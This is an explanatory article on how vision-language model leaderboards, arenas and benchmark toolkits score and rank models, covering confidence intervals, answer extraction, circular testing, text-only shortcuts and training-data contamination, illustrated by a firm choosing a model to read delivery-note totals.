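# Vision-Language Model Leaderboards and the Choice of a Model for Deployment

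## Vision-language models, benchmarks and leaderboards

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user might give it a photograph of a street and ask how many bicycles are in it, or a scanned contract and ask when the contract ends. Many companies and research groups make VLMs, and public leaderboards rank them. Anyone choosing a model for a particular job can use the leaderboards as a starting point.

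Most VLMs join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder, a neural network, divides the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many systems shrink large photographs before encoding them, so small print can be lost.

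People use VLMs to read documents and charts, describe scenes (including for blind users), answer questions about photographs and operate screens. In the last case, a program sends the model a screenshot, the model writes a command, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the program carries it out. *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (Chou, Dunlap et al., 2024) lists captions, maths questions, documents, memes and story writing among the frequent requests in the first two weeks of a public test site for VLMs.

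The newest models can also use tools to work on an image. One task in *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of scientific image reading by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, shows a gel on which a laboratory has separated proteins by weight. The model has to find the spot numbered 22 and estimate its weight from the scale at the side. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a fourfold enlargement, viewed it and gave the correct range, 40 to 50 kilodaltons, within six turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and 20 views of the image and answered 50 to 70. It had apparently measured the height of the printed label "22" instead of the height of the faint spot the label points to. This kind of error is worrying for anyone who wants to read figures off a form, because a number taken from the wrong place on the page can still look plausible.

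### Models that match and models that answer

An older kind of model also connects images with text but writes nothing. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and training pushes the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions. To sort a photograph into a class, a user writes one short caption per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), and CLIP computes how similar the image is to each:

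$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(f(\text{image}),\, g(\text{caption}_c)\big)$$

Here *f* and *g* are the two encoders, and the model selects the caption with the highest cosine similarity. Such a matching model can separate photographs of invoices from photographs of parking tickets, but it cannot usefully read the amount on an invoice, because the user would have to supply every possible amount as a caption in advance.

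Research papers often use "vision-language model" for both matching models and models that write answers. Some of the evidence on how to choose a model comes from matching models, which are convenient to study because many variants are free to download and each predicted class is either right or wrong. A finding about which matching model sorts bird species best may not hold for models that write answers, which can also misread the question, answer in the wrong format, or invent a figure.

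### The delivery notes

For example, a wholesale firm might send out each load with a delivery note that lists the goods. The customer signs the note, the driver photographs it with a phone, and the firm wants to enter the total from the photograph in its accounts. Some notes are creased. Others have a stamp across the last line, or a total that somebody has crossed out and corrected by hand. The firm is choosing among a dozen models, some of which it would rent from their makers and some of which it could download and run on its own machines.

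Reading those totals is the firm's target task. A target task is the job the chosen model will do, including its images, its questions and the consequences of its errors. The consequences are included because some failures do more harm than others. If a model replies that it cannot read a sheet, a clerk spends a minute on it, but a wrong total that looks right goes into the accounts and may stay there. Another firm with the same photographs might only want to know whether the customer signed. That would be a different target task, and quite possibly a different model would be best for it.

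### Benchmarks, leaderboards and arenas

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. VIALS-AA, for example, consists of 161 tasks on scientific images. Each model attempts every task three times and gets credit for it only if all three answers are correct. The scoring rule affects how models compare. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but under the stricter rule GPT-6 Astra scores 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%.

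A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by one or more scores, as Artificial Analysis does with the results of VIALS-AA. The publishers of an open leaderboard compute its scores from fixed benchmarks with published code. On the OpenVLM Leaderboard, for example, anyone with the computing power (or the money to pay for access to commercial models) can rerun a listed model and check its score. Such tables turn a model's free text into a score and combine many scores into one rank.

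An arena is a website with no fixed set of questions, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each model. The best-known site belongs to the company Arena (formerly LMArena, and before that Chatbot Arena), and its table for questions with images is called Vision Arena. The first version, which Chou and colleagues published in June 2024, was based on 17,429 votes. By 13 March 2026, the table covered 102 models and 694,202 votes (Arena, 2026).

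Arena keeps separate tables for text, images, documents, web search and several other uses, and a model's rank can differ between them. At the 2024 launch, image rankings closely followed text rankings, but Claude 3 Opus, which was well ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash on text, was about level with it on images. So the firm with the delivery notes should at least avoid choosing from a text table, and Arena's document table may be closer to its needs than Vision Arena.

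### Confidence intervals and rank correlation

Every score on these tables is an estimate from a limited number of questions or votes. A confidence interval is the range of values for a score that is compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. On 6 October 2025, for example, LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) listed gemini-2.5-pro at 1241 ± 8 and chatgpt-4o-latest at 1234 ± 8. Their intervals (1233 to 1249 and 1226 to 1242) overlap, and the site gave both models rank 1.

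Ranks are less certain further down a table. Arena's March 2026 table gives a rank spread for each model, which is the best and worst place its confidence interval allows. The eighth-place model had a spread of 5 to 16, and the fourteenth-place model, a freely downloadable one from Alibaba, had a spread of 6 to 20. The votes do not establish that the eighth is better than the fourteenth, so rank alone is not a sound reason for a buyer to prefer it.

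Fixed benchmarks have the same problem, though their publishers do not always report the confidence interval. If the 161 tasks of VIALS-AA were a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks, a score of 64% would have a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 71%. (The half-width is 1.96 times the square root of 0.64 × 0.36 / 161, or about 7 percentage points.) Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than this interval suggests, because both are tested on the same hard questions, but a lead of one or two tasks is still too small to show that one model is better.

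Rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the two have nothing to do with each other. A common version, Spearman's, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a leaderboard puts five models in the order A, B, C, D, E, and their accuracy on the delivery notes puts them in the order B, A, C, E, D. Four models are off by one place each, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ comes to 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. That is a high correlation, and yet a firm that took the leaderboard's top model would have missed the best one. If the delivery notes had produced the order A, C, B, E, D, the correlation would again be 0.8 and the firm would have chosen correctly. A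 correlation for the whole list therefore does not settle whether the first place is right, nor how much accuracy a wrong pick would cost, a quantity known as regret.

### Who publishes rankings and who reads them

Academic groups publish some of the rankings. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hong Kong's business school tested 28 models for their *Annual Report on the Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models (2026)*. They wrote new questions because older ones may have appeared in the models' training data, and they call their set "cheat-proof".

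Other rankings come from companies whose business is evaluation, such as Artificial Analysis and Arena. Arena grew out of an academic project, and by June 2026 its paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Some sites, such as CodeSOTA's *AI Vision Arena*, mainly collect other people's numbers.

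Model makers publish scores for their own models and advertise high rankings on other organizations' leaderboards. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), published in August, announces one such ranking in its headline. That leaderboard ranks models that generate images from written descriptions, which is the reverse of what the firm with the delivery notes needs. The announcement's first sentence makes this clear, but a reader who remembers only the headline could easily mistake the model for a strong candidate.

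Arena says that academic researchers, AI labs, news outlets and enthusiasts cite and scrutinise its tables. Banks use them too. In April 2026, MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) gave the bank's readers Arena's ranking as a numbered list of names, without scores or intervals, so they could not tell a clear lead from a tie.

Some intermediaries take more care. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's tables by the Chinese technology site IT之家, prints the margins of error and warns that the scores reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. It also tells readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties and not to compare scores across tables. In the last full week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall table, which is not a vision table, with 1527 ± 10. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was second with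 1520 ± 5, a difference that counts as a tie under the site's rule.

### The leaders in late 2026

On the VIALS-AA leaderboard of 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 61%, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 60%. The gap between the first two was two tasks out of 161. Prices differed far more than scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost only $0.06 per task and scored 59%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored two points higher but cost roughly 30 times as much.

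Vision Arena's spring ranking is already of little use for identifying the leading models. In March 2026 Google held the first two places, at 1288 ± 8 and 1279 ± 10, and CodeSOTA lists gemini-3-pro and gemini-3.1-pro-preview at the top with nearly the same scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added GPT-6 Astra to Vision Arena in September, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in October. A firm using the March table in November would have missed all three models.

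If one of the firm's twelve candidates ranks above another on a public leaderboard, it is reasonable to expect that it will also read more of the delivery-note totals correctly, though how likely this is, and by what margin, is unclear. The training that makes a model good at one kind of image probably helps with others, and the close match between text and image rankings in 2024 suggests that much of a model's ability is general. But reading a gel is different from reading a creased, stamped sheet of paper, and the leading models are so close together that even a small difference between the two tasks could reorder them. The order changes even within VIALS-AA, whose tasks Artificial Analysis divides into eight scientific domains. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall but leads in only three of them.

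## How open leaderboards score and rank models on fixed benchmarks

The same answers can produce different rankings, depending on how a program marks them and which tasks count. The OpenVLM Leaderboard is a good place to see this, because OpenCompass, the open-source evaluation project that runs it, also publishes the software and the detailed results. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes that software, a toolkit that sends benchmark questions to a model, collects its replies and computes the scores.

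### One question through VLMEvalKit

MMBench, one of the benchmarks on the leaderboard, consists of multiple-choice questions about images. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) explain their method in *MMBench* with a simple question, "How many apples are there in the image?" The options are A. 4, B. 3, C. 2 and D. 1, and the right answer is A.

VLMEvalKit stores a multiple-choice question as a table row with the image, the options and the right answer, and builds a prompt from it. The default template, which OpenCompass' *Quickstart* prints in full, gives a hint (if the benchmark has one), the question and the lettered options, in that order, and then asks the model to select the correct answer. The toolkit sends this text and the image to the model as one message.

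Every model gets the same prompt template unless someone has written a special one for it, as the developers of Qwen2-VL and InternVL have for various benchmarks. A shared template penalises models that learned a different format in training, while special templates favour models whose developers wrote one. *VLMEvalKit*, OpenCompass' online introduction to the toolkit, warns that its scores may not match those in a benchmark's original paper, partly because of these differences in templates.

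Image size also affects results. For the Qwen-VL models, VLMEvalKit enlarges small images to about 1 million pixels and shrinks only those above 12.8 million. Qwen's own demo keeps images between 0.2 and 1 million pixels. A 12-megapixel phone photo of a delivery note would therefore reach the model at full resolution under the leaderboard's settings, but with only a twelfth of its pixels if the wholesale firm copied the demo. OpenCompass reports that the larger sizes help with document understanding and other tasks that need high resolution, so the firm could easily get worse results than the leaderboard suggests without ever finding out why.

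When the model then writes its reply, the main settings are the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and the maximum length. EvalScope's *VLMEvalKit Backend*, the manual of another tool that can run VLMEvalKit, gives a default temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token. A sample configuration in the same manual limits the reply to 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a single letter, but a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it gives an answer to score.

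OpenCompass's toolkit had been saving models' replies in spreadsheets, where a cell holds only 32,767 characters, too few for some long replies. In September 2025 OpenCompass added an option to save replies in plain text files instead. Another new option separates a model's reasoning from its final answer before scoring.

### From free text to a mark

*LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid free text. The evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the most likely one as the model's answer. Scores from this method are not comparable with scores from written replies. VLMEvalKit always uses the written reply, which is closer to what users get.

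A model might answer the question about the apples with "A", "4" or "I can see four apples on the table". The toolkit first looks for the letter or text of an option in the reply. If that fails, it can use a language model to match the reply to an option, given the question and the options. Liu and colleagues also let the language model return a dummy letter, Z, when the reply is far from every option.

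This second step changes some scores a great deal. When Liu and colleagues added the language model, VisualGLM-6B, a small model that often ignored the requested format, rose from 39.9% to 63.1%, and Qwen-VL-Plus rose from 64.5% to 79.5%. Among the leading models of the time, Gemini Pro Vision gained 0.8 points and GPT-4V gained 3.6, which turned Gemini's 0.3-point lead under simple matching into a 2.5-point lead for GPT-4V.

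The language model also makes mistakes. Volunteers matched about 420 of the difficult replies by hand, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 91.5%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed on around 85%. Only the difficult replies go to the language model, which limits the effect of its errors. About 8% of GPT-4V's replies needed it, so at GPT-4's error rate Liu and colleagues would have misread about 0.7% of that model's answers. For VisualGLM-6B, 35% of replies needed it, so they would have misread about 3%. According to its documentation, OpenCompass' *OpenVLM Leaderboard* uses the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the extractor for some benchmarks, so errors there may be somewhat more common.

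Someone who reruns a benchmark without paying for a language model gets only simple matching, which may lower the score. OpenCompass says that different versions of the underlying software libraries can also shift results. In August 2025, its developers changed the matching rules to send more replies to the language model. This raised multiple-choice scores slightly, so scores from before and after the change are not quite comparable.

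The more forgiving score may be the wrong one for the wholesale firm to use. If its accounting program accepts only a bare number and the model writes a sentence, the entry fails unless the firm builds its own step to extract the number.

### The circular test

Random guessing on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. MMBench's circular test removes nearly all of the credit a model could get this way. The toolkit asks each four-option question up to four times, shifting the options by one place each time so that the right answer appears once under each letter. The model gets credit only if it is right every time. In the apple example, it gets no credit because it answers only three of the four versions correctly.

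If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting credit is

$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

On 1,000 such questions, the guesser's expected score falls from 250 to about 4. A model that always answers "A" scores zero, because the right answer is option A in only one version. OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%. MMBench also has questions with two or three options, which a random guesser still gets right once in 4 or once in 27 attempts, respectively. The extra versions add less computation than it might seem, since the toolkit can stop at the first wrong answer. For a random guesser, it needs only 1.33 versions per question on average.

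A model that ignores the picture can still guess consistently by always choosing the option "4", wherever it appears, and so keeps its full one-in-four chance of being right.

The test also spreads models further apart. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses at the rest. Its expected scores are

$$S_{\text{single}} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad S_{\text{circular}} = k + \frac{1-k}{256}$$

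A difference in *k* between two models then produces a score gap three quarters that size in the single test and nearly the full size in the circular one, so switching to the circular test should widen the gap by about a third. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between two sizes of the LLaVA-v1.5 model grew much more than that, from 2.1 to 4.7 points. Presumably the order of the options also affected the smaller model's answers when it was not guessing blindly.

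The stricter circular rule also changed which model came first. On the public part of MMBench, GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Max each scored about 85.1% when asked once, ahead of InternLM-XComposer2, a freely downloadable model, with 83.8%. Under the circular rule, InternLM-XComposer2 came first with 79.1%, followed by Qwen-VL-Max with 76.4% and GPT-4V with 74.3%. The order of these three therefore depended on whether models were judged on a single answer or on staying correct when the options were rotated. The wholesale firm probably wants the more consistent model, although its task has no options to rotate.

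The rule is harder to satisfy when a question has more options. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, it gets credit for 81% of four-option questions but only 70% of seven-option ones. *MangaUB* (2024), a Japanese comics benchmark with up to seven options per question, therefore adds a more lenient score for its questions with more options. This score counts a question as correct if the model's most frequent answer across the versions is right.

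### The eight benchmarks in the main average

VLMEvalKit can run hundreds of benchmarks, but the leaderboard's default ranking uses eight. OpenCompass lists them in its documentation.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench v1.1 | 20 abilities, from locating objects to social reasoning | 3,217, of which about 1,900 are in the test part | Circular test; mean of the English and Chinese versions |
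| MMStar | Varied questions, selected to require the image | 1,500 | Share correct; refusals count as wrong |
| MMMU (validation part) | Exam questions from many university subjects | 900 | Share correct, mostly multiple choice |
| MathVista (small test part) | Geometry, charts and word problems | 1,000 | Share correct, after answer extraction |
| OCRBench | Reading text in scenes, documents and handwritten formulas | 1,000 | One point per correct answer |
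| AI2D (test part) | School science diagrams | 3,088 | Share correct, multiple choice |
| HallusionBench | Yes-or-no questions on original and altered images | 1,129, minus those asked without an image | Accuracy by question and by image |
| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine several skills | 218 | GPT-4 Turbo grades each answer |

HallusionBench tests whether models answer from memory instead of from the picture. One question asks whether two orange circles in an optical illusion are the same size. They are in the original picture, but in an altered version one is larger. A model that has only learned that the circles in this illusion are always equal gets the original right and the altered version wrong. OpenCompass reports the share of individual questions answered correctly, how many questions a model gets right on every picture, and on how many pictures it gets every question right.

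MM-Vet is the only one of the eight benchmarks that depends on a judge model. Unlike an extractor, a judge model decides how good another model's answer is. OpenCompass runs this grading once, on the grounds that repeated runs originally showed little variation.

Only OCRBench mainly tests reading text, and only part of it covers documents. Tasks like the firm's therefore make up less than an eighth of the default average.

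### Turning eight scores into one rank

Benchmarks use different scales. MME, another benchmark in the toolkit, gives scores such as 2,261, which would dominate a plain average with percentage scores. The leaderboard therefore converts every score to a range of 0 to 100 before averaging. Among the eight default benchmarks, only OCRBench needs this conversion, and its score is divided by ten. A model that is missing a result on any selected benchmark gets no average.

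The latest version of Duan and colleagues' paper lists the top ten models as of 17 September 2025. SenseNova-V6.5-Pro leads with an average score of 82.2, and the third to sixth models score between 80.4 and 79.9. If each benchmark is treated as a random sample of questions, a rough calculation gives these averages an uncertainty of about one point either way, so the order of those four models is close to arbitrary.

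Even with equal weights, benchmarks on which scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. The ten models score between 86.2 and 88.3 on MMBench and between 62.4 and 81.8 on MMMU. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is therefore about nine times as large on MMMU, although each benchmark counts for an eighth of the total.

The next table uses three of these models and three of the benchmarks. The figures in the first three columns are from Duan and colleagues, with OCRBench scores divided by ten.

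| Model | MMBench | MMMU | OCRBench | Mean | Mean with MMMU counted twice | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT-VL-Chat-V3.0 | 87.5 | 68.7 | 95.0 | **83.7** | 80.0 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 74.7 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 81.0 | **1.67** |
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 81.8 | 80.7 | 83.0 | **82.7** | 2.33 |

Each model wins under one of the three methods. JT-VL-Chat has the highest plain mean because it leads in reading text. GPT-5 wins if exam questions count double. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best mean rank (lower is better) because it never places below second.

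The OpenVLM Leaderboard shows both an average score and an average rank. Ranks don't reflect the size of a lead, so GPT-5's 7.1-point lead over Gemini on MMMU and Gemini's 0.8-point lead over JT-VL-Chat on MMBench each count for one place. Ranks also depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose three new models scored between GPT-5 and Gemini on MMMU and below GPT-5, Gemini and JT-VL-Chat on the other two benchmarks. Gemini's average rank would worsen to 2.67, GPT-5's would stay at 2.33, and GPT-5 would take first place without any change in its answers. Average scores don't have this problem, but averaging scores treats a point on one benchmark as worth as much as a point on another, without good justification.

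A user can partly solve this problem by selecting other benchmarks on the site, which then recalculates the averages. If the firm looked only at OCRBench, the overall leader would drop to sixth among these ten models, with 885 points. JT-VL-Chat would lead with 950, and InternVL3-38B, which the firm could download and run itself, would be one point ahead of the overall leader. This ranking is more useful to a firm that reads delivery notes, but OCRBench is still very different from a test on the notes themselves.

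### Who adds the models

Anyone can submit a model to the leaderboard by writing the code that connects it to VLMEvalKit and sending that code to the project. OpenCompass then helps run the evaluation and updates the table. It accepts open-weight models and proprietary models that the public can reach through a paid API. People who make at least three major contributions to the toolkit can join the author list of its paper.

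This arrangement has helped the toolkit grow quickly. *MME-Survey* (2024), a review of evaluation methods, counted more than 70 models and more than 20 benchmarks in it. The latest version of the paper by Duan and colleagues reports over 450 model configurations and over 330 benchmarks, including sets on medical images, video, charts and computer screens. OpenCompass also keeps separate tables for reasoning and subjective tasks, among others. GPT-5 ranked second on the reasoning table of November 2025 but fifth on the general one.

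Coverage still depends on volunteers' interest and on money. For video, Duan and colleagues tested only a few commercial models because of the expense. A new model can also be missing because nobody has submitted the code yet.

Proprietary models can also lose points because their providers make them refuse certain requests. GPT-4V refused 12% of the questions in OCRBench, and OpenCompass warns that the model's score there may understate its ability. On MMBench it refused 1.8%, mostly questions that asked it to identify a celebrity. Liu and colleagues calculated that answering all the refused questions correctly would have raised its score from 74.3% to 76.2%.

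Counting a refusal as a wrong answer is defensible, because the user didn't get what they asked for. But a wrong total is worse for the wholesale firm than a refusal, so two models with the same accuracy could do very different amounts of harm.

The eight default benchmarks are public, so their questions may have entered models' training data. Partly for this reason, Duan and colleagues now also report results on private tests. As of February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led these with 66.6, followed by Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, with 65.4. SenseNova-V6.5-Pro, which had led on the eight public benchmarks five months earlier, was fifth with 55.6. This drop makes the earlier lead a weak reason to choose the model, but it does not prove that the lead was undeserved, because other models had improved in the meantime and the private tests cover different skills.

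The subject scores differ even more. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on creative tasks, at 92.0, but only 42 on general perception, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 74. On infographics, the closest of the five categories to documents, Gemini scored 76 and Qwen 75.

### Two other designs

LMMs-Eval, a toolkit by Zhang and colleagues, covers more than 50 tasks and evaluates many models with the same procedure. They argue that no evaluation can combine wide coverage, low cost and freedom from contamination (the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data). A large set of fixed questions gives wide coverage, but it takes time to run and may leak into training data. An arena gets fresh questions from its visitors but needs tens of thousands of votes.

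Zhang and colleagues offer two compromises. The first, LMMs-Eval Lite, saves money by using fewer questions. A program turns each question and its image into a vector, then picks a subset so that every question left out is close to one that stays in. The team compared the scores of six versions of LLaVA on the full and reduced sets, and on four datasets the correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. Agreement on the MME benchmark was too low, so they kept all its questions. Six versions of one model are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues say that Lite is meant for checking a model during development, not for full comparisons between model families, so a buyer shouldn't rely on it for those comparisons.

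The second compromise, LiveBench, collects new questions from over 60 news outlets and from online forums. A model cannot have memorised a front page that appeared after its training ended. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a more recent benchmark, also keeps changing. The drawback is that scores from March and June are based on different questions.

Even a shared evaluation procedure can produce scores that need checking. In the LMMs-Eval results, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 1.7 on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, while the other listed models scored between 25.5 and 73.8. A failure to match the model's replies to the expected format seems a more likely cause than poor image understanding.

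Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a commercial ranking that covers image tasks along with many others. It combined ten evaluations in September 2026, according to *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*, the company's page on one of the ranked models. Most concern office work, coding, science and factual knowledge, and the index ranks text-only models alongside those that accept images. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods, now lists nine evaluations. Both versions include GDP.pdf, which, judging by its name, involves documents. MMMU Pro, a harder version of MMMU, is an additional test outside the index. A high rank is therefore only indirect evidence that a model reads images well.

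### Top scores in 2026

MMMU Pro no longer separates the leading models. On Vals AI's *MMMU Pro leaderboard* (2026), dated 1 September and since archived, Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 90.6%, Claude Opus 5 second with 89.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash fourth with 89.1%. The first eight models were within 2.4 points of each other. With roughly 1,700 questions, each score is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, so the first few models are effectively tied. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost less than a thirteenth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.1.

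Models still have more room to improve on tests of reading text. In the March 2026 table of *OCRBench v2* (2026), the successor to OCRBench, KDL Frontier led with an average of 68.1, ahead of NVIDIA's downloadable Nemotron 3 Nano Omni with 65.8 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 63.4. The column for extracting information is probably the most relevant to the delivery notes. The three models rank in reverse order there, with Gemini at 93.9, Nemotron at 93.3 and KDL Frontier at 92.2. KDL Frontier's overall lead comes partly from parsing, where it scored 40.7 and Gemini scored 27.1.

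Newer benchmarks require models to produce finished work instead of choosing a multiple-choice answer. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) has 200 private tasks, developed by Google DeepMind, in which a model works through drawings, schematics or clinical scans and produces a report, spreadsheet or marked-up image. The model can use tools for up to 250 turns. A judge model, GPT-6 Luna, checks the result against about 70 weighted criteria per task, and the headline score counts only the harder criteria. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%.

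## Errors and shortcuts in fixed vision benchmarks

A model can score well on an image benchmark without being good with images. It may work out the answer from the wording of the question, or the question may have been in its training data. A good model can also lose points because the answer key is wrong or the scoring program can't parse its reply. Researchers have measured all of these faults, which are large enough to matter when two models are only a point or two apart.

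### Questions that a model can answer without the image

The standard check is the text-only test, in which an evaluator removes the images, sends the model the same questions and counts the right answers. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses. If a blind guess succeeds with probability *g* and the text-only score is *s*, the share of questions that the model can really answer from the text is about

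$$k = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, gave this test to more than twenty language models. On MMMU, a benchmark of university exam questions, Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without images, while random guessing scores 22.1%. By the formula, it could answer about 27% of the questions from the text alone. The vision version of the same model scored 44.4% with the images, only 1.5 points higher.

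"Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?" examined six benchmarks and found questions that could be answered without the image. Some needed only general knowledge ("What is the capital of Nebraska?"), and others contained the answer ("What is the shape of the round dirt circle?").

Chen and colleagues then built MMStar, one of the eight benchmarks in the OpenVLM Leaderboard's default average, to exclude such questions. The team ran eight language models on every candidate question without its image and dropped any question that more than two models answered correctly. This automatic filter reduced the pool from 22,401 questions to 11,607, from which human reviewers picked the final 1,500.

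In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) repaired MMMU in a similar way. They had four language models answer each question ten times without the image, requiring an answer even when a model replied that it couldn't see the image. They discarded a question if at least three of the models got it right more than half the time. They also raised the number of options from four to ten and made a second version of the test, in which the model receives only a photo or screenshot of the whole question.

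GPT-4o's score fell from 64.7% to 54.0% when questions had ten options instead of four. A model that knew some answers and guessed blindly at the rest would have lost only about 6 points, so GPT-4o had probably also been ruling out implausible options. Its score fell further, to 49.7%, on the photographed questions. Some models did much worse on these. VILA-1.5-40B scored 14.1%, barely above chance, compared with 46.8% on typed questions with four options. The photographed version is closer to the wholesale firm's task, since the model receives everything on a delivery note as part of a picture.

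The older benchmarks, which leaderboards still use, did not get these repairs. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the text-only test on 18 benchmarks with five newer models, mostly their makers' smaller and cheaper ones. The models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, the set of school science diagrams. After correction for guessing, this means they could answer roughly 37% and 56% of the questions without the images.

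In *DatBench*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran 27 small models without images on 33 datasets and discarded 54% of about 471,000 questions. They also say that language models can answer over 70% of VQA-v2, a large set of questions about photographs, without the images. One of their examples is "What color is the toilet?"

The 70% figure for VQA-v2 is far higher than any single model would score, because a question counted as solvable if any of the 27 models answered it correctly. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and 27 random guesses at such a question would almost certainly include a correct one. A more useful measure is how many points the models lose without images. Joshi and colleagues found a loss of 60.2 points on counting tasks but only 13.0 on maths, so a high score in maths may mostly reflect a good language model.

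They also discarded 40% of the document questions, but about 100,000 of the 119,000 questions in that group are about book covers, so the figure may not apply to the wholesale firm's delivery notes. Nobody can guess the total on a delivery note from the words "What is the total?", so a test on the firm's own photographs would require the model to look at them.

MMStar, whose creators chose questions meant to require the image, has held up fairly well. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on it with and without the images. The models' average accuracy was the same both times on 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%). On 164 of those 303, however, all three models were wrong both times, so the result doesn't show that those questions can be answered without the image.

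Degtiarev and colleagues estimated how many ties chance would produce by shuffling the text-only results among the questions 999 times and recounting. The average was 17.0%, so the actual figure exceeded chance by 3.2 points, or about 48 questions. The excess was largest in maths and science, where outside knowledge probably helps most.

The audit also found a weakness in the text-only test. Without the image, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, compared with 1.1% for Ristretto-3B, another small model. A model that does not guess will seem to depend on images more than one that always picks an option, even if both have learned the same information.

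Some newer benchmarks include such checks from the start. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish-language benchmark, includes a text-only test and a test in which the model gets the image and the options but no question.

### Contamination

Even a question that needs its image may be contaminated, meaning that it is in the model's training data. The simplest check is to search the training data for the benchmark's questions, which developers sometimes do but outsiders rarely can. *MMBench-Live* cites Meta's report on Llama 2, which found that over 16% of the samples in MMLU, a text-only exam benchmark, were contaminated.

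Chen and colleagues tried an indirect method. Most VLMs start from an existing language model, so they compared each VLM without images to the language model inside it:

$$\text{leakage} = \max(0,\ S_{\text{VLM, no images}} - S_{\text{language model}})$$

If a VLM answers questions without their images better than the language model it was built on, its image-and-text training data may have included those questions. Sphinx-X-MoE, a VLM built on Mixtral-8x7B, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points above Mixtral. With the images it scored 44.8%, only 1.2 points higher.

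Part of the difference may arise because a plain language model can refuse to answer or reply in the wrong format, and further training can fix both problems without exposing the model to test questions. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this happened. When they showed Mixtral two worked examples first, its MMMU score rose from 25.7% to 35.1%, which cuts the supposed leakage from 17.9 points to 8.5. For another model, Monkey-Chat, the same adjustment on the SEED benchmark cuts it from 28.5 points to 3.5. The method is good for finding suspicious cases, but the size of the gap does not measure how much a model memorised.

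Other detection methods use the probabilities a model assigns to text, which tend to be unusually high for text it was trained on. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that later training on human feedback can erase this signal. It also reports that training on altered copies of test questions can raise scores almost as much as training on exact copies, so a developer who removes only exact matches may still have a contaminated model. Another method, TS-Guessing, hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. A model that wasn't trained on the question is unlikely to reproduce the exact option.

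A tester can also change what an image shows so that a memorised answer no longer helps. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) takes this kind of approach.

Contamination can change the ranking of models as well as raise their scores. *MMBench-Live* cites experiments in which even limited contamination helped larger models more. An equal increase in every score would matter much less for choosing a model.

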